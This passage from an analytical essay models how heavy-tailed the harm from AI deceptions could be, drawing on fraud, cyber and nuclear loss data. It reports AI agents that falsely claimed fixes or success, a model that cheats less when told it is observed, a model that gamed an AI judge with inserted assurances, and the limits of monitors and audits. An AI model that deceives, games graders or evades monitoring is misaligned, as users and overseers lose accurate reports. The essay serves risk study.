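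The results on model size were less consistent. Larger Qwen3 models made more coherent errors on easy questions and somewhat less coherent errors on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Separately, Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate a program that searches for the minimum of a mathematical function. As model size increased, bias fell much faster than variance, so the models learned the right target faster than they learned to pursue it reliably.

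If this pattern holds for more capable systems, chosen deceptions should be rare, and Hägele and colleagues expect failures to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But they measured errors in general, many of which are honest mistakes in the sense used here. Their method also needs a well-defined correct outcome, which, as they acknowledge in a later summary, limits what it can show about hidden objectives.

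### Criticisms of the incoherence measure

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that error-incoherence is a ratio. A model with a tiny bias and a slightly larger variance scores as very incoherent, but the score doesn't show how dangerous the bias is. In the mixture above, 999,999 of every million deceptive acts are habitual, yet the remaining one accounts for 77% of the expected harm. The critique also argues that the results on model size mostly don't support the claim that larger models are more incoherent, and that a deceptive system could look incoherent but friendly while being measured.

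In the comments on the critique, one of the researchers agreed that "coherence" was a confusing name for their measure, which was closer to how consistent errors were across repeated attempts. One reader defended the paper, arguing that a capable system with a wrong goal should usually know the best way to pursue it and so fail the same way each time. Another pointed out that the best strategy in some games is random. A poker player who bluffs unpredictably is deceiving for a purpose, but would score as highly incoherent.

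The poker example reflects a general property of the measure. Suppose a model cheats in a share p of its attempts at a task, and score each attempt 1 if it cheats and 0 if it doesn't. With squared error, the total error is p, the squared bias is p² and the variance is p(1 − p), so the incoherence is 1 − p. Anything that happens in a minority of attempts therefore counts as mostly incoherent, whatever its cause. In peralice's experiment, the added line cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7% of attempts, which by this calculation raised its incoherence from 66% to 93%, even though responding to observation is one of the better signs of purpose.

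Incoherence also doesn't imply that severities are thin-tailed, and Hägele and colleagues don't claim that it does. In their example, an AI system means to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. Losses from industrial accidents can be heavy-tailed even though the accidents have no purpose, because the damage depends on what the failing system controls. If an erratic system fails at random across tasks whose stakes have a tail index of 1.1, the harm from its failures also has a tail index of 1.1. Purpose would change that index by k, but the harm would be heavy-tailed even without it.

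### One flaw, many acts

Even when copies fail erratically, their failures may not be independent, because the copies can share the same probability of failing. If a faulty update raises the chance of a false report from one in 100,000 interactions to one in 2,000, each report is still unpredictable and its incoherence is still 99.95%, but every user's risk rises fiftyfold at the same time.

Trout and colleagues report that three model providers account for more than 80 percent of deployments, so a defect in one provider's model could affect many companies. Hägele and colleagues cite evidence that the errors of different models become more alike as the models get larger. If so, a company that uses several providers may have less protection than it expects.

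Suppose the severity of each deceptive act in the running example is exponentially distributed with a mean of $300. If the 10,000 expected acts are independent, the standard deviation of the year's total is about $42,000, or 1.4% of the expected $3 million.

Now suppose that only 5,000 of the expected acts arise independently, and that the shared model has a hidden flaw. Each year there is a 1% chance that some change in circumstances triggers the flaw, producing 500,000 deceptive acts, or about one in every 2,000 interactions. The expected number of acts is still 5,000 + 0.01 × 500,000 = 10,000, and the expected total is still $3 million.

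In 99 years out of 100, the harm comes to about $1.5 million. In the other year, it comes to about $150 million. The standard deviation of the yearly total is about $15 million, about 350 times as large as before. Half the expected harm now comes from one year in 100, even though the worst single act in that year typically costs only about $4,000 and would not stand out in a list of severities.

In this example, the correlation between the harm from any two interactions is only about 0.0001, which an auditor comparing pairs would never notice. It still greatly increases the variance of the total because a billion interactions form about 500 million billion pairs. Even a correlation of one in a billion would double that variance.

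Spreading the same use over ten unrelated models would make the annual harm vary less. If each model had its own 1% chance each year of a flaw that produced 50,000 acts, some flaw would appear in about one year in ten and cost about $15 million. The expected harm would be the same, but the standard deviation would fall by two thirds. Dividing the use among a thousand companies that all rely on one model would make each company's loss smaller, but a flaw in that model would affect all of them in the same year.

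### Acts or causes

When forecasting a year's total harm, it is more useful to group acts by cause than to treat each one separately. The harm from a widespread flaw is roughly the number of acts it produces times their mean severity. If the number of acts per flaw follows a power law, the harm per flaw does too, even if the severity of individual acts is thin-tailed. Premise 1 can therefore hold for causes even if it fails for acts.

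Whether a company counts acts or flaws also changes how much evidence it has. A million recorded acts that come from 20 flaws provide only 20 observations of how large a flaw can become. The standard error of a tail index estimated from those 20 observations would be more than a fifth of the index.

Shared weights also change the meaning of ε. One chosen deception per million acts could mean that every model deceives in this way once in a million acts. It could also mean a 1% chance that the company's model is disposed to do so once in 10,000 acts, and a 99% chance that it has no such disposition. The expected harm is $13 million a year in both cases, but in the second the company either never suffers a chosen deception or suffers about one a year, at $1 billion each.

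A clean record is much more informative in the second case. After one year without a chosen deception, the probability that the model has the disposition falls from 1% to about 0.4%, and after five years to less than 0.01%. This assumes that the company would notice a chosen deception and that the disposition had a fair chance of producing one each year. If the disposition depends on circumstances that haven't arisen, such as access to far more valuable systems, the clean years are no evidence against it, and every copy may meet those circumstances at about the same time.

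## Why the harm from a deception could vary so widely

The rest of the argument depends on premise 1, that severities are heavy-tailed. Nobody has measured how severe AI deceptions are, so the case for this premise has to start from how such a distribution could arise. Some deceptions may have much higher stakes than others, harm may grow while a deception stays hidden, and a small fault may set off a much larger failure. The second possibility matters most here, because it would affect lies more than open mistakes.

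### Unequal stakes

Habitual deceptions occur regardless of the stakes. If the harm they do is proportional to what depends on them, their severities have the same tail index as the stakes. Many stakes have heavy-tailed distributions. For example, organisation sizes roughly follow *Zipf's law*, a power law with an index of about 1, so about half as many organisations have over 2,000 employees as have over 1,000.

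Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, used this to explain the sizes of data breaches. They studied 956 losses of personal records, mostly in the United States, between 2000 and 2008. Above about 70,000 records, the number lost followed a power law with an index of about 0.7. Their explanation has four steps:

1. The largest losses grow faster than the organisation does. Among universities and listed companies, the loss that only 1% of breaches exceeded grew as the number of employees to the power of 1.3.
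2. A breach ten times as large therefore needs an organisation about 10^(1/1.3), or 5.9, times as large.
3. Under Zipf's law, organisations above that size are 5.9 times rarer.
4. Breaches ten times as large are therefore 5.9 times rarer, which gives a tail index of 1/1.3, or 0.77.

This is close to 0.7, but it rests on the assumption that a thief who gets into an organisation is about as likely to take a huge number of records as a few. Maillart and Sornette inferred that assumption from how close the two figures are, so the match can't also test it.

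A lie told to one employee also rarely puts a whole company at risk. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, 2026) covers 2,402 cases of people defrauding their own employers. The median loss was $126,000 in organisations with fewer than 100 employees and $123,000 in those with 10,000 or more. It varied far more with the fraudster's position, from $50,000 for ordinary employees to $475,000 for owners and executives. These medians can't show whether the largest losses grow with the size of the organisation, but they suggest that the stakes of an AI deception depend less on the size of the organisation using the system than on what the system and the people who trust it control.

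### Limits, reversal and sign-off

Companies can limit how much harm a deception could do by restricting what a system may spend or change. Under the Pareto distribution with α = 1.1 and a mean of $300, capping each loss at $10,000 would affect only about 15 acts in 10,000 but would halve the expected harm.

Such protections are common. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million tool calls, which are single actions such as running a command or sending a message. About 80 percent came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73 percent seemed to have a human involved in some way. Only 0.8 percent of the actions looked irreversible. (Anthropic's own model, Claude, made these judgements, and it couldn't see how customers checked the work afterwards.)

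Irreversible actions are a concern for the tail even at 0.8 percent. If deceptive acts were spread across actions in the same proportions, 80 of the 10,000 acts in the running example would involve something irreversible, nearly as many as the 100 acts that make up the worst 1 percent. Human involvement was also less common on the most complex tasks (67 percent) than on the simplest (87 percent).

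Deception can weaken each of these protections. A spending limit restricts the agent, but not a manager who acts on the agent's false claims. People will try to reverse an action only if they know they can. Replit's agent said the deleted database was unrecoverable, and if Lemkin had believed it, a temporary loss might have become permanent.

Sign-off adds little protection if the approver, human or automatic, relies on the same false report. Yang and colleagues cite a model that was trained to simulate software environments and learned to insert assurances of success into its output. An AI judge gave it higher scores, but its predictions became no more accurate.

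### Harm that grows while it is hidden

Suppose that a deception conceals a fault. The harm starts at x₀ and grows exponentially at rate g until somebody discovers the deception, which happens at a constant rate d. After time t,

harm = x₀e^(gt)

chance that the deception is still hidden = e^(−dt)

The harm exceeds x only if the deception stays hidden for longer than ln(x/x₀)/g. Putting that time into the second formula gives

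P(X > x) = e^(−d × ln(x/x₀)/g) = (x₀/x)^(d/g)

This is a Pareto distribution with α = d/g. Severities would follow a power law even if the stakes were the same every time.

If harm doubles every three months, g is (ln 2)/3, or about 0.23 a month. When discovery takes six months on average, d is 1/6, 61% of hidden deceptions survive each doubling, and α is about 0.7, so mean harm is infinite. If discovery takes two months instead, 22% survive each doubling and α is about 2.2, so the mean is finite. The mean becomes infinite once the average time to discovery reaches about 4.3 months.

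Reed and Hughes (2002) showed in *From gene families and genera to incomes and internet file sizes* that exponential growth stopped at a random time produces power laws. They used this to explain the sizes of cities, incomes and computer files. *Thresholded Power Law Size Distributions of Instabilities in Astrophysics* (2015) traces the idea to work by Willis and Yule in 1922 on the distribution of plants and animals.

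Growth doesn't have to be smooth. If the harm also fluctuates at random, with volatility σ, the index is the positive solution of

½σ²α² + (g − ½σ²)α − d = 0

With a monthly volatility of 0.5 and the same expected growth, the index of 2.2 falls to 1.6, while the index of 0.7 rises slightly to 0.8. Volatility moves the index towards 1 from either side, but the mean is still finite only if d exceeds g.

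The rate of discovery doesn't have to be constant from the start, either. *On the Emergence of a Power Law in the Distribution of COVID-19* (2020) points out that only the longest durations need to become exponentially rarer. People could catch most lies in the first week, in any pattern, and the power law would still appear if they then discovered the rest at a steady rate.

### Why a lie differs from an open error

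If an AI had told the truth instead of lying, nearly all the growth in harm that followed the lie would have been avoided. Harm from an unconcealed error can grow just as fast, but people usually notice a large unconcealed error sooner than a small one, which completely changes the tail of the distribution of harm.

Suppose that harm grows exponentially as before, but the rate of discovery is k times the current harm. Then

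P(X > x) = e^(−k(x − x₀)/g)

The harm from a fault that nobody hides has an exponential tail, because people become more likely to find the fault as it grows. A successful lie hides that growth by keeping the books balanced or the status report green, even though the same fault is compounding at the same rate.

In the table, the harm starts at $100 and grows by about $23 a month at first. The rate of discovery starts at one in six per month.

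| Growth of harm | Rate of discovery | Severity distribution | Chance of exceeding $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | Constant | Pareto, α = 0.7 | 1 in 28 |
| Exponential | Rises with the square root of the harm | Weibull, heavy-tailed | 1 in 440,000 |
| Exponential | Rises in proportion to the harm | Exponential | practically nil |
| Linear | Constant | Exponential | practically nil |

The reason to expect heavier tails from deception is therefore narrow. It applies only when the harm compounds and the lie keeps the chance of discovery from rising much as the harm grows. An honest mistake that nobody happens to notice can also meet both conditions, though nothing is working to keep it hidden.

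The collapse of Barings Bank is an extreme case of losses growing while they were hidden. Nick Leeson, its head trader in Singapore, began hiding losses in 1992. Hansard (1995), the record of debates in the British Parliament, gives the cumulative loss as more than £20 million at the end of 1993, more than £200 million a year later and £827 million when the bank collapsed in February 1995. (Peters and colleagues give £1.3 billion, which is probably the same loss in dollars.) The roughly tenfold rise during 1994 is equivalent to the loss doubling about every 3.6 months.

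The losses grew unevenly. According to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995), Leeson had won back the year's losses at one point in early February, and a quarter of the eventual gross loss came on a single day. Concealment gave him time to keep trading. He also controlled the office that processed his trades, and the managers in London kept sending money without setting a limit.

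### Fraud losses against time

Barings is famous because it was so unusual. ACFE's cases are a better test of the model, since 89 percent of them involved deliberate concealment.

| Time to discovery | Share of cases | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months or less | 33% | $40,000 |
| 7–12 months | 23% | $100,000 |
| 13–18 months | 9% | $150,000 |
| 19–24 months | 13% | $168,000 |
| 25–36 months | 9% | $250,000 |
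| 37–48 months | 4% | $429,000 |
| 49–60 months | 4% | $800,000 |
| Over 60 months | 5% | $1,115,000 |

The assumption about discovery is fairly accurate. The shares imply that, each month, about 7% of the frauds still hidden were discovered in the first year, 6% in the second year and 4% in the next three years.

The assumption that losses grow exponentially does not hold. If losses doubled every three months, a fraud lasting 54 months would cost about 33,000 times as much as one lasting nine. Frauds in the longer band actually cost 8 times as much and last about six times as long, which is much closer to linear growth. ACFE puts the overall rate of loss at $9,400 a month.

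The table compares different frauds when they were discovered and doesn't follow any one of them over time. If investigators catch the fastest-growing frauds early, individual frauds grow faster than the table suggests. But the figures for surprise audits also fit linear growth. At organisations that used them, the median duration of a fraud was half as long (8 months, against 16) and the median loss was half as large ($74,000, against $149,000), though those organisations may have been better run in other ways.

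Fraud losses vary far more widely than they would if each loss grew linearly and frauds were discovered at a constant rate. Those conditions would produce an exponential distribution. With the actual median of $104,000, only about one loss in 800 would then exceed $1 million, whereas the real share is one in five.

In this data, most of this spread must come from how fast different frauds take money, and much less from losses growing while a fraud stays hidden. The typical monthly loss ranges from $1,200 for cash-register schemes to $41,700 for false financial statements. Frauds by one person and frauds by three or more both lasted a median of 12 months, but the median loss was $55,000 with one person and $324,000 with three or more.

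### How quickly people find AI deceptions

People find many AI deceptions far sooner than they find fraud. In one case that Yang and colleagues describe, a coding agent said it had fixed a database that was missing tables, but the developer restarted the server and got the same errors. Anthropic found that its agent Claude Code typically works for about 45 seconds before it stops, and that in early 2026 only one stretch of work in a thousand lasted longer than about 45 minutes. A developer who is watching therefore has many chances to notice a false report.

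If discovery took an hour on average and harm doubled every three months, α would be about 3,000 and the harm from almost every deception would have no time to grow. But α depends on the ratio of the doubling time to the discovery time. An agent that sends false instructions to other agents could do harm that doubles every 20 minutes, and α would then be about 0.5 if discovery still took an hour on average.

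The deceptions that take longest to discover also determine the shape of the tail. Suppose that people find 99% of deceptions within an hour and the rest after six months on average, with harm doubling every three months. Very large losses are then a hundred times rarer than if all deceptions took six months on average to find, but the tail index is still 0.7. Current records would hardly show these slow discoveries. Every case whose handling Yang and colleagues traced began with a user's challenge, so their data leave out lies that nobody questioned.

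Better monitoring could shorten the delays. Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares an agent's report with the record of what it did. It scored 93 out of 100 on 419 real reports, using a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI reviews its internal coding agents' sessions within 30 minutes after they end.

These methods need intact records, and so far agents have mostly not tampered with them. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue kept by an organisation that evaluates AI systems, lists 44 cases of agents acting against their users' clear intentions. The agents didn't effectively disable a monitor or erase the evidence from their logs in any of these cases, so routine monitoring could have caught them all. But METR can't rule out worse incidents that companies missed or didn't disclose.

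A fixed deadline for detecting deceptions limits the worst harm more than a faster average detection time does. If harm doubles every three months, a yearly audit that never missed a deception would cap the harm at 16 times its starting value. But the audit must not depend on the deceiver's own account. Barings had internal and external auditors, and neither found the losses.

A hidden fault may also do no further harm. A skipped test may hide nothing, and the agent that falsely said it had saved a user's files could destroy only those files. The forgotten cloud database that Al Hasan and Biswas describe cost the same every month.

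### Chains of reliance

Harm most plausibly compounds when other work builds on a false claim. Yang and colleagues warn that an agent's wrong account of its progress can mislead the agents that take over from it. If several later tasks rely on the claim, and several more rely on each of those, the number of affected tasks can grow exponentially.

Reed and Hughes cover this case too. Suppose that each affected task leads to r more on average, with r above 1, and that in every round there is a chance p that somebody finds the original lie and stops the chain. The number of affected tasks then has a tail index of

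α = ln(1/(1 − p))/ln r

If each task affects two more and the chance of discovery is 30% per round, α is about 0.5. If the chance is 60%, α is about 1.3.

Checks between tasks also thin this tail by reducing r. If each affected task misleads fewer than one other on average, chains die out by themselves, and very long ones become exponentially rare unless a single claim can mislead a huge number of tasks at once. The agents' honest errors spread along the same chains, so deception makes this tail heavier only if lies are harder to trace than those errors.

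### Thresholds

A small difference can also tip a system into a much larger failure. At the end of 1994, Barings had about £350 million in capital and just over £200 million in hidden losses. The Reserve Bank of Australia notes that the bank might have survived if the losses had been discovered then. Two months later, they were more than twice its capital.

Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, models such jumps mathematically. In the model, a single number represents the state of the AI system, and a control parameter c, which could represent computing resources or the intensity of an attack, varies at random. The system stays in a safe state, with zero loss, until c exceeds a critical value c*. The safe state then disappears and the system jumps to a distant state, causing a loss that increases with the size of the jump. Perrier calls this a toy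 model and does not test it on data.

Perrier concludes that the losses have a Pareto-like tail, but this depends on how the loss changes just past the threshold c*. If the loss there is proportional to (c − c*)^(−m), it is largest close to the threshold. The loss then exceeds y only when c is within a distance of c* proportional to y^(−1/m), and the probability of that is also proportional to y^(−1/m). The tail is therefore a power law with α = 1/m, even if c itself is thin-tailed.

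If the loss instead grows as (c − c*)^m above the threshold c*, a very large loss requires a very large c, so severities are heavy-tailed only if c is. The jump in Perrier's main example grows this way, with m = 1/2. The proof assumes that the jump is infinite at the threshold but then uses the formula for a jump that grows from zero, so it doesn't show that thresholds in general produce power laws.

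A threshold can concentrate harm even without a heavy tail, as rare chosen deceptions can. Perrier suggests monitoring the control parameter and keeping it well away from the critical value. For a company, that could mean holding enough cash to absorb a hidden loss, or automatically stopping an agent when its spending or number of actions passes a set level. The company's own systems have to track these figures, because an agent hiding a loss may also misreport its spending.

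## What losses from fraud, cyber incidents and accidents show

Hidden growth, unequal stakes and thresholds can each produce a heavy tail, but how heavy depends on quantities that nobody has measured for AI deceptions. Banks, insurers and engineers have recorded losses for decades, including some caused by lies, hidden faults or software that many organisations shared. Most estimates for these losses put the tail index near or below 1, where a few events make up a large part of the total. But most of the databases leave out small losses, and AI deceptions are mostly small.

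### Bank losses and fraud

In 2002 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, collected data on more than 47,000 operational losses from 89 banks. Only some of these losses were frauds. *The modelling of operational risk* (Moscadelli, 2004) pooled the losses into eight business lines and found that extreme value theory described the largest ones well.

*Infinite-mean models in risk management* gives his tail indices as 0.7 to 1.2. Six of the eight are below 1, which implies an infinite mean, but only two are far enough below 1 that sampling error is unlikely to explain the gap. Cirillo and Taleb (2016), in *Expected shortfall estimation for apparently infinite-mean models of operational risk*, name three business lines with an infinite mean: corporate finance, trading and sales, and payment and settlement.

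Pooling losses from banks of different sizes can produce a heavy tail even if no single bank has one. For example, if losses at each bank were exponential with a mean proportional to the bank's size, and bank sizes followed Zipf's law, the pooled losses would have a tail index of about 1. Moscadelli's indices describe the industry as a whole, so they may be a poor guide to the risk at any one bank.

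In *Infinite-mean models and the LDA for operational risk* (2006), Nešlehová, Embrechts and Chavez-Demoulin raised concerns about how such extreme tails affect risk management. Cirillo and Taleb credit them with defining the "one loss causes ruin problem", in which a single loss can exceed a bank's required capital, or even its entire value, if the mean is infinite. Cirillo and Taleb reply that no bank can lose more than it is worth. But that limit leaves out harm that spreads from the bank to others, and the severity of an AI deception includes harm to anyone.

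Fraud alone looks no less heavy-tailed. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* cites a tail index of 0.65 for the size of detected frauds in companies. This estimate will be too low if larger frauds are more likely to be detected.

### Stolen records

Maillart and Sornette's index of 0.7 applies to data breaches above about 70,000 records. They found much the same distribution of sizes in companies, schools, government agencies and medical organisations. The number of breaches rose steeply until July 2006 and then levelled off, but the distribution of their sizes hardly changed.

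The power law fails below 70,000 records, and they argue that this is because the database is missing small breaches. They cite an estimate that 100 to 150 million of the world's 600 million computers were compromised at the time. Each infection could expose the few identities stored on one machine, but the database leaves out such small thefts.

Wheatley and colleagues later studied 619 breaches of more than 50,000 records between 2007 and 2015. The index for these breaches fell from 0.57 to 0.37 over the period, while the yearly number of large breaches barely changed. Part of the difference from 0.7 may come from their model's ceiling on breach size. If the very largest breaches are scarce because of a ceiling, the curve below it can be flatter, which means a lower index.

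### Cyber losses in money

Advisen, a commercial database, lists 132,126 cyber events between 2008 and 2020, but only 4,667 of them have a recorded loss. In *The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events*, Shevchenko, Jang and colleagues (2022) report that 85% of these losses were below $2 million, 1.4% were above $100 million, and 0.17%, or about eight events, were above $1 billion. The largest 0.5% of losses added up to about as much as all the rest.

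A lognormal distribution fitted to the losses has a median of $108,000 and a mean of $16.8 million. These figures imply a σ of about 3.2, so the worst 1% of losses would make up about 80% of the expected total. The distribution predicts that 0.20% of losses exceed $1 billion, close to the actual 0.17%. It is less accurate at $10 million, predicting that 7.7% of losses exceed that amount when the actual share is 5%.

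Largely the same researchers reached a more alarming result in *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (Malavasi, Peters and colleagues, 2021). They applied the Hill estimator to 3,792 losses from the same database and typically found a tail index below 0.5. They concluded that cyber losses generally have an infinite mean, whatever the business sector or type of event.

Hill estimates below 1 are weak evidence of an infinite mean, so they don't necessarily conflict with the lognormal fit. A lognormal always has a finite mean, but data from one as spread out as the fitted one would also give low estimates, about 0.75 from the largest 5% of values and about 0.4 from the largest half.

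Records from France cover small losses much better. Dacorogna, Debbabi and Kratz (2022), in *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk*, used complaints to the Gendarmerie, which polices rural areas and the outskirts of cities. Among 60,985 complaints with a stated loss, the median was €522, the mean €3,477 and the maximum €8.1 million. The researchers checked about 1,100 of the largest entries by hand and found some in which a missing decimal point had turned €500.00 into €50,000.

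Their method fits the whole distribution at once. It gave a power law above about €10,000 with an index of 1.24, so the mean is finite and the worst 1% of cases cause about 40% of the expected loss. A maximum-likelihood fit to the losses above the same threshold gave an index of 1.02, which would make the expected loss more than €16,000 per case, nearly five times the recorded average.

Dacorogna and colleagues prefer 1.24 because that curve follows the largest losses more closely, but the two methods' estimates differ by about nine times the margin of error stated for 1.24.

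An index for stolen records doesn't automatically apply to money either. Malavasi and colleagues cite a study in which the loss grew as a power of the number of records. If that power were 0.7, an index of 0.7 for records would become an index of 1 for money. Shevchenko and colleagues, however, found no clear relationship between the number of records and the loss.

### One fault, many victims

The most recent study, *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026), uses insurance claims made between 2020 and 2024 to measure how many organisations a single cyber event affects. A language model separated isolated claims from those with a shared cause and named the cause. This produced more than 150 events with at least two victims each, from over 5,000 claims. Henderson and colleagues checked 600 claims by hand and found four errors, all among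 the 300 that the model had assigned to shared events.

They measured each event by the number of policyholders who claimed, giving more weight to years with fewer claims. They avoided insured losses because policies don't cover losses below the deductible or above the limit, and open claims contain provisional figures. The count seems a reasonable substitute, since the four events from the period that had already appeared on a list of cyber catastrophes all ranked among the ten largest. Those four included the breach of the file-transfer program MOVEit and the faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike.

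Using the test that Clauset and colleagues devised, they found a power law plausible. Artificial datasets fitted worse than the real one 52 percent of the time, far above the 10 percent cut-off. Their exponent of 1.74 corresponds to a tail index of 0.74, so events ten times as large are 5.5 times rarer. (One equation in the paper uses 1.74 where it needs 0.74, but the result is right.)

Henderson and colleagues did not rule out a lognormal distribution. Over 10,000 resamples of the data, the lognormal and a power law with a cutoff both fitted slightly better on average than the pure power law, but the differences were not significant. They used the pure power law for their forecasts because they wanted the worst case.

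They expect an event the size of MOVEit about every 4 years, one ten times as large every 28 years, and one a hundred times as large, costing up to $200 billion, every 206 years. The standard deviation of the 206-year figure across the resamples is 621 years, so the forecast is little more than a guess. The estimates for the largest events are also inconsistent with the power law. The average wait is 474 years for an event 250 times as large as MOVEit and 906 years for one 1,000 times as large, which makes the larger event 1.9 times rarer, but a power law with this index would make it 2.8 times rarer.

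The historical record is a partial check on the forecast. If MOVEit cost $1 billion, the list of catastrophes contains nine events at least ten times as costly in 28 years, while the forecast allows for one. Henderson and colleagues reply that most of the losses date from 1998 to 2004. If they start in 2005 and compare with CrowdStrike's $1.7 billion instead, only one event is at least ten times as costly. The forecast therefore looks either about right or nine times too low, depending on the period and the dollar figure.

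They conclude, reassuringly for insurers, that a cyber event costing more than $100 billion should be much rarer than a natural disaster of that size, of which there have been five in the past 20 years. But with an index below 1, the expected yearly loss depends on the largest possible event. If events of $2 billion or more happen every 4.2 years, the expected loss is about $4.7 billion a year with a ceiling of $200 billion and about $9.7 billion with a ceiling of $2 trillion.

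Henderson and colleagues suggest that real events may be self-limiting. During the NotPetya malware outbreak, companies that heard about other victims shut down their own computers before the infection reached them.

### Nuclear accidents

Engineers estimate the risk of a nuclear accident by listing the events that could start one and working out how likely the safety systems are to fail in each case. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (Sornette, Maillart and Kröger, 2012) compares such estimates with experience. Even the most cautious figure, one damaged reactor core per 10,000 years of operation, implies about one such accident in the history of nuclear power. There have been three to five, depending on whether Fukushima counts as one or three. The analysis also implies 0.1 large releases of radioactivity over that history, but there have been two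 to four.

These numbers are too small to prove much, so the researchers also used a list of 99 nuclear incidents between 1952 and 2009 that killed someone or did more than $50,000 of damage. The damage followed a power law with an index of about 0.7. The engineers' curve had a much thinner tail and underestimated the frequency of losses above $1 billion by a factor of about 100.

Sornette and colleagues blame cascades, in which each safety barrier that fails multiplies the damage and may cause the next to fail. Similar mathematics describes a false claim spreading through a chain of tasks. Analysts who consider one nuclear plant at a time and assume its surroundings are normal will miss many of these cascades. For example, an earthquake or flood can disable several reactors and the roads to them at once.

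After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, the rate of incidents fell by about 70 percent, but Sornette and colleagues found no significant change in how damage was distributed. Their test was weak, though. One version used groups of 25 incidents, which gives an index of 0.7 a standard error of about 0.14, so it could easily have missed a change from 0.7 to 0.9.

The largest accidents may not follow the same power law as the rest. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) calculates that a pure Pareto distribution would need an index of 0.4 to account for them. Its tests instead identify them as "dragon kings", outliers produced by a separate process in which an accident runs out of control once it passes a certain size. In that case, a curve fitted to ordinary accidents would understate the worst ones. A record of habitual deceptions would similarly understate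 the harm from rare, deliberate ones.

### The estimates compared

| Losses | What the index measures | Data | Tail index | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banks' operational losses | Money | Over 47,000 losses | 0.7 to 1.2 | Pools banks of very different sizes |
| Data breaches, 2000–2008 | Records | 956 breaches | 0.7 | Small breaches missing |
| Data breaches, 2007–2015 | Records | 619 breaches | 0.57, falling to 0.37 | Depends on the ceiling |
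| Cyber losses in Advisen | Money | 3,792 losses | Mostly below 0.5 | A lognormal could look the same |
| French cyber complaints | Money | 60,985 losses | 1.24 or 1.02 | Depends on the method |
| Cyber events with several victims | Policyholders | Over 150 events | 0.74 | No direct measure of money |
| Nuclear incidents | Money | 99 incidents | 0.7 | Few events, of many kinds |

The agreement around 0.7 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the rows measure different things and several researchers worked on more than one of them. The choice of fields also favours heavy tails. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* set out to collect examples with an index of 1 or less, and notes that Swiss regulators use default index values between 1 and 2 for most large damage claims.

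These studies don't settle whether the tails are power laws. Maillart and Sornette tested a power law against a stretched exponential, a family that includes heavy-tailed curves but not the lognormal. Wheatley and colleagues compared several versions of the Pareto distribution and found strong evidence for one with an upper limit. An upper limit and a lognormal both make the largest events rarer than a pure power law predicts, and with so few large events, the two are hard to tell apart.

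Choosing a lognormal or a power law makes little difference to the share of harm in the tail, because a lognormal as spread out as the one fitted to Advisen is at least as concentrated as most power laws with a finite mean. The choice does affect estimates for losses larger than any on record. Under the Advisen lognormal, the chance of a loss above $100 billion is about one in 130,000. It would be about one in 15,000 if losses above $1 billion, which are 0.17% of those observed, followed a power law with an index of 0.7.

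### What a reporting threshold changes

The list of nuclear incidents leaves out small losses because it has a formal minimum. Advisen also misses many small losses, because it relies on news reports, official sources and outside vendors, which rarely cover a loss of a few hundred dollars.

The mean loss in the French complaints depends on which small losses are counted. French prosecutors generally take up cases only from €500, so Dacorogna and colleagues also give figures for losses of at least that amount. Leaving out the smaller losses removes nearly half of the cases but less than 3% of the money, and raises the mean from €3,477 to €6,460. Another 147,052 complaints gave no amount or an amount of zero. If none of those involved a loss, the mean across all complaints would be about €1,020.

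The next table applies a threshold of $1,000 to the running example of 10,000 deceptive acts.

| Severity distribution | Acts counted | Acts in the record | Share of all harm | Mean loss | Share of recorded harm from the worst 1% of records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto, α = 1.5 | All | 10,000 | 100% | $300 | 22% |
| Pareto, α = 1.5 | $1,000 or more | 316 | 32% | $3,000 | 22% |
| Lognormal, σ = 2 | All | 10,000 | 100% | $300 | 37% |
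| Lognormal, σ = 2 | $1,000 or more | 546 | 65% | $3,600 | 16% |

Counting only losses above $1,000 makes the average act look ten or twelve times as harmful as it is. Under the Pareto distribution, this cutoff doesn't change the worst 1%'s share of the total, because α is the same above any threshold. Under the lognormal, that share falls by more than half, because losses above $1,000 are less unequal than the full set.

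Counting more trivial acts has the opposite effect. Adding 90,000 deceptions that cost $1 each to the 10,000 from the Pareto distribution lowers the mean from $300 to $31 and raises the share of harm caused by the worst 1% of acts from 22% to 45%, although the costly acts are the same. Any claim about "the worst 1%" therefore depends on how many trivial acts are counted. The share of harm from the worst ten acts, or from acts above $10,000, would hardly change.

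The losses missing from Advisen could greatly change how concentrated the harm appears. Shevchenko and colleagues' figures for each category imply an average recorded loss of about $10.8 million. If the events without a recorded loss cost nothing, the average across all events would be about $380,000, and the worst 0.5% of events would account for more than four fifths of the total loss instead of half. Nobody knows how many of the events without a recorded loss actually cost nothing.

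Leaving out losses below a fixed threshold doesn't change the measured tail index, but leaving out losses that never become public may. Suppose the chance of a loss becoming public rises with the square root of its size. A true index of 1.2 would then appear as 0.7, making the tail look heavier than it is. The same arithmetic applies to a system that deceives more often when the stakes are high. The data would show the true index only among losses so large that all of them become public. Insurance claims make the tail look lighter than it is, because payments stop at the policy's limit.

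### What carries over to AI deceptions

The tail index is the most useful of these results for AI deceptions because, unlike the averages and percentage shares, it doesn't depend on how many trivial acts a database includes. AI systems can tell a vast number of lies that waste a few minutes each and that no loss database would record.

An index alone can't give the expected harm, however. For a power law above a level u, acts above u contribute

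P(X > u) × u × α/(α − 1)

to the expected harm per act. If one deception in 10,000 cost more than $10,000, this would be $3 at α = 1.5, about $5 at 1.24 and $51 at 1.02. If only one in a million did, each figure would be a hundred times smaller. The other fields offer a plausible range for α, but they offer nothing on how often an AI deception becomes serious enough for anyone to record a loss.

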